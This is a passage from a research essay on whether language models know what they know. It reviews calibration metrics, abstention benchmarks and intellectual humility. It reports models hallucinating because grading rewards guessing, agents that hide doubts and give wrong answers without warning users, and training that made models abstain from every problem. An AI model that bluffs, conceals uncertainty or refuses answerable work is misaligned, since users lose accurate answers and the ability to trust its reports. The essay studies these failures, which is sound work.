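In principle, AUROC and the M-ratio can rank models in opposite orders. A model with a d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.8 has a meta-d′ of 1.6, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than that of a model with a d′ of 1 and an M-ratio of 1, whose meta-d′ is only 1. Someone choosing a model to rely on would probably want the more skilled one. The M-ratio is more useful for testing whether a model's confidence makes full use of the information behind its answers.

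Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) seemed to show this reversal in practice. He asked four small open models 8,000 factual questions, testing each model at seven randomness settings, and used token probabilities to measure confidence. In the first version of the paper, Mistral had the best AUROC (0.861) and the worst M-ratio (0.852), while Gemma-2 had the worst AUROC (0.752) and tied for the best M-ratio (1.048). *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), repeats the result.

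Cacioli has since withdrawn it. The theory applies to choices between fixed options, such as true and false, not to open questions like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" The first version had calculated d′ from how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, which is also what meta-d′ measures. The ratio therefore compared two nearly identical quantities and would have been close to 1 for almost any model. A fault also made the marking program reject correct answers from the wordiest model too often.

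The current version corrects many of the marks and replaces the M-ratio with the percentage by which knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is correct. This measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC. Some of the original findings held up, including large differences between models and between subjects. Gemma-2's confidence reduced the uncertainty by about 28% in pop culture but only 8% in science and technology, the weakest subject for all four models. Confidence also remained useful for filtering answers. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama 3 and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2.

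The correction also undermines a comparison in the survey. Liu and colleagues contrast M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence, as evidence that it matters how confidence is measured. They credit the higher range to another paper, but it matches Cacioli's first version. The lower range comes from Dai and Wang, who tested much larger models on different questions. Dai and Wang also calculate d′ from confidence on right and wrong answers, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to their ratios too. In their data, the M-ratio and AUROC rank all six models in the same order.

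The comparisons within a single model are safer, because the questions stay the same and only the scale changes. Replacing the 0–100 scale with a 0–20 scale raised meta-d′ for every model, for example from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 0–5 scale was worse than either.

Even on true-or-false questions, the M-ratio may not separate skill from self-monitoring as well as the theory predicts. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends meta-d′ wherever researchers can use it, but acknowledges recent work that challenges the M-ratio's independence from skill and from a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

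### Overconfidence and difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on trivia, logic, reading comprehension and spotting false answers. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from the US law school entrance exam. Most models were underconfident on easier tests, such as science trivia.

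LifeEval is a test designed to study difficulty on its own. It gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was under 10%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 81%, while the true probability was 92%.

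People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. Confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so the same weakness can cause both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. A single average figure for overconfidence therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

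Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. But a model can do well on this test by knowing a lot about death rates, since the uncertainty is in how long people live. Noticing gaps in one's own knowledge is a different skill, and reasoning may not help with it as much. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of reasoning made models more accurate on tasks with digits but worse at judging whether they were right.

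### Hindsight

The students in Nelson and Narens's experiment stopped studying when they wrongly felt sure. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots correct this kind of overconfidence after doing a task. In three of their five studies, people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after the main round. They received no feedback during that round.

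One study used a game like Pictionary, in which players guess what 20 sketches show. People expected to get 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT-4 scored about the same, 12.5, but its estimate rose from 13.2 before the game to 16.1 afterwards. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10.0, got 0.9, and then estimated 14.4.

The paper's results are more mixed than Bittel suggests in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news story that says only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations. In a 22-question trivia quiz, Claude Haiku 3.5 lowered its estimate of its score from 14.8 to 13.7, close to the actual 13.2. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had underestimated its score and raised its estimate. The people got 11.5 right but lowered their estimate from 11.2 to 9.7, which is lower than guessing would produce.

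People were also poor at judging which of their individual answers were right. Their AUROC in that quiz was 0.50, so a listener could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to trust, while Sonnet's was 0.65. People's AUROC was 0.52 when they predicted American football results, and neither chatbot in that study did better by a statistically significant margin.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels, such as how hard an answer was to recall, and they presume that chatbots have no such feelings. Gemini's Pictionary score fits that explanation, but the Claude results are harder to reconcile with it. Those models may have used clues in the questions or their own earlier answers in the conversation, but the study was not designed to test whether they did.

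### Recent models

The newest models in the hindsight study date from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Rounding and overconfidence persist in newer models. In Dai and Wang's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.08 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.15, and the confidence ratings of both still clustered on a few round numbers. The hard–easy effect will probably persist too, because it appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

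As models improve, sensitivity becomes harder to measure because they make fewer mistakes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares five OpenAI models on 108 diagnostic questions. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92 and the smaller GPT-5-nano had 0.64, but more accurate models did not always score higher. GPT-4.1-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC, 0.79 against 0.87. However, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano each got about six questions wrong and GPT-4.1-mini got four, so a different confidence on one or two answers could change the order. The study has no AUROC for GPT-5.5, its newest model, and concludes that testing stronger models requires harder cases.

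Tests that penalise wrong answers measure something closer to what users need. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no points for declining to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Model A from the earlier example should therefore answer everything, and would score 70 − 30 = 40. Model B should decline the 30 questions where its confidence is 23.3%, and would score 63 − 7 = 56. A test that counted only right answers would put Model A ahead, 70 to 63.

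On this index, Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. GPT-5.5, an earlier leader on accuracy, answered 57% correctly, so knowledge has improved. But Claude Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

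That result doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge. When Claude Fable 5.1 answered, it was right about 74% of the time. A model with excellent calibration could produce the same figures by answering whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong, but so could a model that answered almost everything regardless of its chances. The index can't distinguish between them because it counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals but doesn't measure the model's confidence.

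## Recognising problems that have no answer or no single answer

Every question on a factual test like AA-Omniscience has an answer, even if the model can't give it. But many problems that call for wisdom have no answer to look up, or have several that sensible people could defend. A model needs to identify at least roughly why such a problem has no single answer, because the reason determines what kind of reply would be useful.

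### Seven kinds of intractable problem

Johnson and colleagues trace intractability to three causes: ambiguous goals, outcomes to which nobody can assign probabilities, and best options that take more computing to find than is available. They list seven kinds of problem under these causes. They do not pair each kind with a response, but some responses fit a given kind much better than others.

| Kind of problem | Why optimisation fails | Example request | A fitting response |
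|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The values have no common scale | "Should I take the job abroad or stay near my ill father?" | Lay out the trade-off and leave the choice to the user |
| Transformative choice | The outcome changes the preferences that would judge it | "Would I be happier with children?" | Describe what parents and childless people report, and explain why that cannot settle it |
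| Radical uncertainty | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | "What should I study to be employable in 2060?" | Sketch several futures and look for a choice that does tolerably in most |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | "Will it rain on my wedding day in five months?" | Abstain from a forecast and give the usual range for the month |
| Shifting process | The pattern in past data is changing | "Set next year's stock orders from our last five years of sales" | Start with a small order that the shop can revise |
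| Unfamiliar situation | The case is far outside past experience | "What dose suits a patient with this very rare disorder?" | Ask for the patient's history, then defer to a specialist |
| Infeasible computation | The best answer exists but would take too long to find | "Find the best possible timetable for our school" | Give a good timetable and say that a better one may exist |

Willa, the mother with the quarrelling children, faces incommensurable values. Daphne's patient is an unfamiliar case, and the political consultant's election is radically uncertain. A single request can also involve several of these kinds of problem. For example, the person considering the job abroad has to weigh career against family, but years in another country may also change what they want from either.

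A flat "I don't know" is rarely the best reply to any of these requests, but it is much easier to score than the alternatives. Most evaluations therefore measure whether a model answers or abstains (declines to answer or says it does not know).

### The abstention rule

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and takes away k points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

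p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p − k + pk is above 0, which rearranges to

p > k / (1 + k)

A penalty of 1 gives the 50% threshold of AA-Omniscience. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise it to 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining.

The choice of penalty can reverse a verdict. At a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 43 on AA-Omniscience would fall to about 67 − 3 × 24 = −5, less than it would get for saying nothing at all. (This doesn't show bad judgement, since the test doesn't use that penalty.)

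### Why ordinary grading teaches guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to explain why models invent answers. The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

Kalai and colleagues show that any model pretrained to produce plausible text could also be used to classify statements as valid or false, and that its rate of false output will be at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Both rates can be low where the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

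Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth may still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented details. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that shows how this could happen. Four models were given 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This method reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who judged the models by accuracy alone would have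 rejected it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, and scored the answers that way, the method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

They also stated penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

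Training experiments support the claim about incentives more directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems, giving them less credit for saying "I don't know" than for a correct answer, but more than for a wrong one. On a set of competition problems, the most cautious version cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With standard training methods, however, some models learned to abstain from every problem, so Arora and colleagues had to change the method as well.

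Grading is probably not the whole explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two others: human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and a proof by Xu and colleagues implies that no language model can match the truth on every input. Even with that limit, a model may avoid making things up, because it can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers.

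Stating a penalty in the prompt also makes the task easier than it is in real life. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model advising on a lift's weight limit has to infer that a wrong answer would do more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym.

### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of abstention, ran 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions mixed with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: questions with no known answer, a false premise, an answer that may have changed since training, an answer that depends on personal opinion, a missing fact, or an unclear intention. In one example of a missing fact, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how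 much to give without saying what the dog weighs.

These groups overlap only partly with the seven kinds of intractable problem. The dog's dose, for example, is easy to calculate once the owner supplies the weight, so a model that fails on this question has overlooked a missing fact, which is a simpler problem than radical uncertainty.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often models abstained on unanswerable questions. Models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer, but some abstained on almost none of a medical set with missing patient details. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences like these but not small ones.

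Most surprisingly, reasoning training improved accuracy but reduced abstention by 24% on average. This result came from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy further, while abstention stayed flat or fell. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the models often invented it and carried on. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

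In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) retested the finding on newer open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions still abstained less reliably than the ordinary versions, and less reliably than people. The 83 people included in the analysis also spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

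When a model identified the missing information, it did so within about the first quarter of its reasoning, so the extra writing did not go into finding the problem. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. Before special training, the leading and open models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. After ordinary reward training on such questions, one Qwen3 model detected the gap in 77.8% of cases but abstained in 63.6%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating it.

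In Nelson and Narens's terms, this is monitoring without control. One encouraging sign is that control may be easier to fix than monitoring. When Gu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained nearly every time they detected a gap.

### The current frontier

For MetaMedQA, an older medical test, Griot and colleagues (2025) removed the correct option from some multiple-choice exam questions. They found that twelve models, all now outdated, still gave confident answers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 194 questions written from research papers on the Arctic. Each question had two versions, one with the right option and one with a wrong option in its place. Both versions included the option to abstain.

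| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points across the eight models in the study, but the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both abstained often even at a high reasoning setting, so a model trained to reason can still abstain.

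Small increases in abstention would be understandable if the models couldn't identify the right answers, because they then couldn't detect that those answers were missing. But the accuracy figures imply that Sol picked the right option about 57% of the time when it was there, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. When that option was removed, Sol nearly always picked another. Astra picked the right option about 34% of the time and almost never picked a wrong one. If it had abstained whenever the option it would have picked was removed, its abstention rate would have risen to about 97%, but it reached only 74%.

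Perhaps the models had been choosing the most plausible option on the list, which is often correct, and then moved to the next most plausible. That would explain how a model can do well on multiple-choice tests without detecting when every option is wrong. However, some of the "wrong" options may be defensible, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed any of them.

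### Asking a question

The best reply to the dog's owner is to ask what the dog weighs. AbstentionBench and the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues both count that reply as an abstention, the same as "I don't know". Their scores therefore cannot distinguish a model that helps the owner find a safe dose from one that doesn't.

The abstention rule extends easily to cover questions. Let q be the chance of being right once the user has replied, and c the cost of bothering the user. Asking is then worth

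q − (1 − q) × k − c

Suppose a correct dose earns 1 point, a wrong dose loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. A guess at the dog's weight has a 10% chance of being right, while asking subtracts 0.1 points and raises that chance to 95%. Guessing is then worth 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 and asking 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the model should ask. If errors are harmless and the model is already 90% sure what the user means, guessing is worth 0.9 and asking 0.85, so it should answer without asking. Tsvilodub and colleagues make the same point informally when they warn against refusing every vague request.

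A model also has to work out what to ask. QuestBench, one of the datasets in their study, is useful for this because its makers removed one needed fact from each school mathematics problem, which leaves one obvious question to ask. Real requests are vaguer. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests treating a failure to abstain as an answer to a different question from the user's. For example, someone who asks which city would be nicest to live in may get an answer about which city most people like. Comparing the two questions would show what the model had assumed about the user, and the model could then ask about that.

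### Noticing when circumstances change

One way to test context adaptability is to change a single circumstance and see whether the response changes. Several of the experiments above do this, though their designers had other aims. QuestBench removes one fact, Wilcox and colleagues remove one option, and Kalai and colleagues change only the penalty for a mistake. In each case, models' responses changed in the right direction on average, but not enough. Human participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study also adapted to the stakes, taking longer when a correct answer earned extra points.

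These tests all check whether a model switches from answering to abstaining. Willa's case is harder because the model has to change its advice if one child is exploiting the other. To test this directly, researchers could add that detail and check whether the model withdraws its advice to compromise, then add an irrelevant detail, such as the children's hair colour, and check whether its advice stays the same. Without the second check, a model that changed its advice at every new detail would get a perfect score.

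### When someone has to choose anyway

The abstention rule treats declining as free. Often it is not. If a patient may be having a heart attack, a doctor who withholds treatment until she is sure has also made a decision, and possibly a fatal one. The rule can allow for this. If doing nothing is worth a points instead of 0, acting pays when

p > (k + a) / (1 + k)

If the penalty is 3 points for a wrong action and there is no penalty for doing nothing, a model should act only when it is at least 75% confident. This threshold falls to 25% if the penalty for doing nothing is 2 points, and to zero if it is 3. In those two cases, a model that has learned to abstain below 75% would be dangerously passive.

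Sometimes a model can take a middle course, which Arora and colleagues call a "fallback". This is any safe way of stopping short, such as undoing changes to a database, telling the user about the difficulty or handing the task to another model. They trained a model to use fallbacks in the game Minesweeper, where moves are irreversible, and it made fewer errors and also won more often. However, the approach depends on a fallback being available. In another of their tests, a maze, the designers placed a safe square within easy reach of the start, but many real decisions have no safe option so close at hand.

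Johnson and colleagues suggest a similar default for AI systems, a bias towards inaction when an action would be harmful by one of several conflicting human norms. They add that a system would need to learn what those norms are and avoid overconfidence about them. But inaction can also violate norms. For example, a system that declines to report suspected child abuse respects the family's privacy but doesn't protect the child.

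The rule does not work for incommensurable values, because p is the chance of being right and there may be no right answer. Suppose the woman with the ill father has to reply to the job offer by Friday. A model that tells her it cannot weigh a career against a parent is correct but does not help her decide. It could instead ask what her father wants, find out whether the employer would hold the post for three months, and explain which losses she could later repair. AbstentionBench would give this reply the same mark as the unhelpful one.

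## Whether intellectual humility is more than calibration and reasoning ability

The rules for abstaining, asking and acting need only an accurate estimate of the chance of being right and a value for each outcome. This motivates the reductive thesis, that intellectual humility is no more than calibration and reasoning ability. On this view, a system with accurate confidence and strong reasoning will hedge, ask, defer and revise exactly when doing so is worthwhile, so developers don't need to train humility separately.

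### The case for reduction

Suppose Daphne, the cardiologist, gives her own diagnosis an 80% chance of being right. A right diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and consulting her colleague loses 0.1. If she acts alone, her expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If her colleague would be right 90% of the time, her expected score from deferring is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5, so she defers. If he would be right only 75% of the time, it is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 − 0.1 = −0.1, so she relies on herself.

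Revision follows from the same kind of calculation. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the diagnosis. A test then gives a result that is eight times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, so the odds become 4 to 8 and her confidence falls to 33%. Treating the patient on that diagnosis would now be worth about −1.7, so she looks for another diagnosis.

Daphne never needs a separate disposition to be humble. The thesis also implies that if a system's confidence is already accurate and the system already acts on that confidence sensibly, extra training in humble behaviour can only make it hedge or defer too much.

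*The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility* (Church, 2016) defends the philosophical position closest to this view. Church, with Peter Samuelson and others, had earlier described intellectual humility as holding a belief as firmly as it deserves. He abandoned that definition because of cases like Tim, a hypochondriac who believes that every headache is a brain aneurysm. Tim has had scans and knows that the evidence is against him, but he cannot shake the belief. Church doesn't think Tim is arrogant, because Tim recognizes how little evidence supports his belief.

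So Church changed his definition to concern how well supported people take a belief to be, rather than how firmly they hold it. He then allowed for blameless mistakes. For example, Aaron buys a phone because of its excellent reviews, unaware that the manufacturer's bots wrote many of them. He overrates his evidence, but he had no reason to suspect the reviews were fake. In Church's final version, intellectual humility is accurately tracking how well supported one could blamelessly take one's beliefs to be. Church and Barrett use the same definition in *Intellectual Humility* and place humility between arrogance and diffidence, much as good calibration lies between overconfidence and underconfidence.

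Tracking is stricter than calibration in one respect. It also requires metacognitive sensitivity, since it means knowing which of one's beliefs have good support.

In another respect, Church's definition is less strict than the reductive thesis needs. Tim meets the definition because he tracks his evidence, yet he may still spend the night in an emergency department, and nobody would want a medical AI to behave that way. The reductive thesis therefore needs its other ingredient, reasoning ability, to turn an accurate belief into a sensible action.

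### Owning one's limitations

In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) think no account of humility based on accurate belief can be enough. They describe a man who correctly believes that his opinions on current affairs are wholly unjustified, but who still makes proclamations about economics and foreign policy and turns hostile when anyone questions him. He is plainly not humble, even though he judges his own beliefs accurately. They add that someone could judge her beliefs accurately and still form them carelessly.

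Their alternative is that humility means being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Attentiveness means that a limitation comes to mind when it matters. Someone who thinks about little else is servile. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it and that it causes bad results, admitting it and acting accordingly, caring about it, and regretting it without hostility. Their examples of people who know their limitations but don't own them include an associate dean who knows he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically and blames the recession, and a student who cheerfully concedes that he can't construct an essay and doesn't mind.

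On this account, we should expect humble people to be well calibrated, because people who watch for their own errors are more likely to notice when they are overconfident. This reverses the reductive account, in which good calibration produces humble behaviour.

Church counters that someone could own every limitation and still brag wildly about her strengths, which would make her humble and arrogant about the same subject at once. He compares this to recommending a man as kind and humble, then warning that the man is an arrogant jerk. Whitcomb and colleagues hold that a fully rational person could not be both, but Church replies that few people are fully rational. The combination seems easy enough to produce in a machine, for instance a chatbot that always admits it has no access to today's news but overstates the quality of its legal advice.

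But Church concedes that many philosophers think he has described some other virtue, such as intellectual honesty. If necessary, he would accept that tracking is only one requirement of humility and add a social one. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, answers a similar complaint, that the owning account leaves out respect for other people. He assigns some of that respect to other virtues and argues that owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people.

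Defenders of the reductive thesis can reply that the bluffing pundit's beliefs and reasoning may both be sound, since he wants attention and bluffing gets it. If he wanted his listeners to end up with true beliefs, accurate confidence would lead him to admit his ignorance. This is a good reply, but it means that humility requires suitable goals as well as accurate confidence and good reasoning. A language model does not get suitable goals just by becoming more capable, and a model whose training rewarded users' approval might have the same reason to bluff as the pundit.

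Whitcomb and colleagues partly agree with this revised thesis. They describe a greedy manager who cultivates every disposition on their list because his employer promotes humble people. They count him as humble, though they deny that his humility is a virtue. So a model could acquire humility through rewards if it acquired all of the dispositions. The dispositions to care and to feel regret would be the hard ones, because they may have no equivalent in a machine.

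A review from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) argues against including motives, emotions and behaviours in the definition of intellectual humility, because any questionnaire would then have to measure them, even when they are not necessary to humility or do not accompany it. Researchers who study machines can follow this advice and still study behaviour by measuring recognition and action separately.

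### Evidence from people

In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo did not find that people who tend to think in probabilities are humbler than people who think in terms of yes and no, either in 279 students or in two nationally representative samples of 269 and 270 people. They should have found this difference if humility were only a by-product of thinking well about probabilities.

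In the two national samples, the researchers did find that the same person was humbler about political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as simply true or false, even after accounting for how extreme each belief was. Humility may therefore depend less on a general habit of mind than on how someone holds a particular belief. The results are correlational, so they don't show whether teaching someone to hold a belief as a probability would make them humbler about it.

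In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) turned the owning account into a questionnaire. Its scores predicted open-mindedness even after controlling for education, the wish to look good and other measures of humility. But education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and people like to claim both humility and open-mindedness. The Berlin group's finding that intelligence added little to the prediction of wisdom scores once other predictors were included is stronger evidence that the ability to reason differs from the tendency to reason wisely.

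Whitcomb and colleagues also predict from the owning account that humble people will overclaim, or pretend to know things, less often. They describe a teacher who says "I've never heard of that person" where others would nod thoughtfully. They offer the prediction as plausible and do not claim to have tested it.

### Does better reasoning bring better self-assessment?

The reductive thesis has two versions when applied to machines. The first is a definition of humility as accurate confidence plus good reasoning. The second is a prediction that models will become humble as they become more capable, without anyone aiming for it. Evidence can refute the prediction without refuting the definition.

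Some of the most direct evidence against the forecast is Sha and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning improved models' answers but harmed their self-assessment. Developers often train small models on the written reasoning of large ones, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues report that this also reduced metacognitive sensitivity. The best performers did not always have the highest sensitivity, and in some model families the smallest reasoning model had higher sensitivity than the larger ones.

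Sha and colleagues attribute this to the many intermediate steps that larger models write, which help with the answer but give the model more to evaluate. But all their tasks involved manipulating digits, and long calculations may be an unusually bad case because they offer many chances for error. Liu and colleagues cite two further studies with similar results. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Hwang and colleagues found no correlation between reasoning ability and awareness of difficulty, even when models only had to judge the complexity of simple reading exercises.

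The evidence on model size supports the forecast more. Liu and colleagues report that larger models consistently tend to have better metacognition across several measures, including confidence and the ability to report internal states. Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, which the older GPT-4o could not. Advani found that asking small reasoning models to reflect on their work could do harm below roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, because they introduced new mistakes while correcting old ones.

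These studies cover mostly very small models and large commercial ones of unknown size, so they provide little evidence about models of intermediate size. Larger models also differ in their training, and raw sensitivity rises with skill at the task. The M-ratio was designed to account for skill, but it has its own problems. Still, what Sha and colleagues saw in digit tasks may not hold for every more capable model.

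*Think²* (2026) suggests that the organisation of reasoning matters more than its length. The researchers had models plan, monitor and evaluate their work in a set cycle taken from educational psychology, and successful self-corrections tripled. The models were evidently capable of some of the self-assessment that was missing from their ordinary reasoning.

This evidence counts against the forecast much more than against the definition. Developers seem to have to aim for accurate confidence separately, even if larger models make it easier to achieve.

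### Knowing without acting

A model's accurate confidence is of little use to a user if the model doesn't express it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer flatly, so the user has no warning about the 15 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues review work in which models had information that predicted their own failures but did not change their approach. AI agents have more opportunities to go wrong in this way because they use tools over many steps.

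Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied what agents do when evidence conflicts with what they already believe, or when two sources conflict. They scored three behaviours, with GPT-5 as the judge:

- **Identify** measures whether the agent recognised a specific conflict or missing fact before its final message. The score, called F1, rewards catching real conflicts and penalises false alarms.
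- **Solve** is the share of recognised gaps after which the agent made a new tool call and then finished properly, without repeating an earlier call. It credits the attempt, whether or not the answer was right.
- **Escalate** is the share of wrong final answers to conflict questions in which the agent told the user about a specific uncertainty, such as two sources that gave different dates.

Some of the tests paired a factual question with two contradictory passages. Accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower than on the same questions with consistent passages, and GPT-5 fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. The other tests used three existing benchmarks that require search and many steps: GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. From these, the researchers chose questions where the model, without tools, had given a wrong answer and said it stood by that answer when asked.

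The study covered five configurations, each a language model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Their results on the GAIA conflict questions, in percentages except for the number of questions, were:

| Harness and model | Questions | Accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra, Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 93 | 16.1 | 57.3 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
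| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 81.8 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 49 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 63.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 53.8 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

The paper lists the OpenHands model as GPT-5.2 in one place and GPT-5 elsewhere. Several of these figures are based on only a few answers. Claude Code's accuracy implies two wrong answers out of 11, so its 50% Escalate rate represents one of those two.

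Sun and colleagues then plotted every agent's results on every benchmark and fitted curves through the points. The more accurate agents were less likely to flag their remaining mistakes. Escalate fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high, and Solve fell from about 45% to under 10%. Identify showed no clear trend.

A perfectly calibrated agent could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't refute the reductive thesis. Suppose one agent answers 80 questions with 95% confidence and 20 with 50% confidence, and warns the user about the 20. It gets 4 wrong in the confident group and 10 in the other, so it flags 10 of its 14 mistakes, or 71%. A better agent answers all 100 questions with 95% confidence, gets 5 wrong and flags none of them. Its Escalate rate is zero, though it is just as well calibrated. Escalate counts only wrong final answers, so improving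 an agent can lower its rate by removing the mistakes it would have flagged.

This explanation doesn't cover everything. On BrowseComp, Claude Code had an Identify score of 90.0%, an accuracy of 55.2% and an Escalate rate of zero, so it gave about 52 wrong answers without one specific warning. A calibrated agent that is right 55% of the time has an average confidence of 55%, so it would have seriously doubted many of those answers. Either Claude Code was much too confident by the end, or its doubts never reached the user. Reductionists could blame the first on poor calibration, but the second would mean that calibration wasn't enough. The study did not measure confidence, so its results fit both possibilities.

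Agents usually came across the relevant information early. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first tenth of the run. The same was true of mentions of the model's original answer in runs that ended correctly. An agent can mention an answer without recognising a conflict, but the timing suggests that many agents had enough steps left to follow up.

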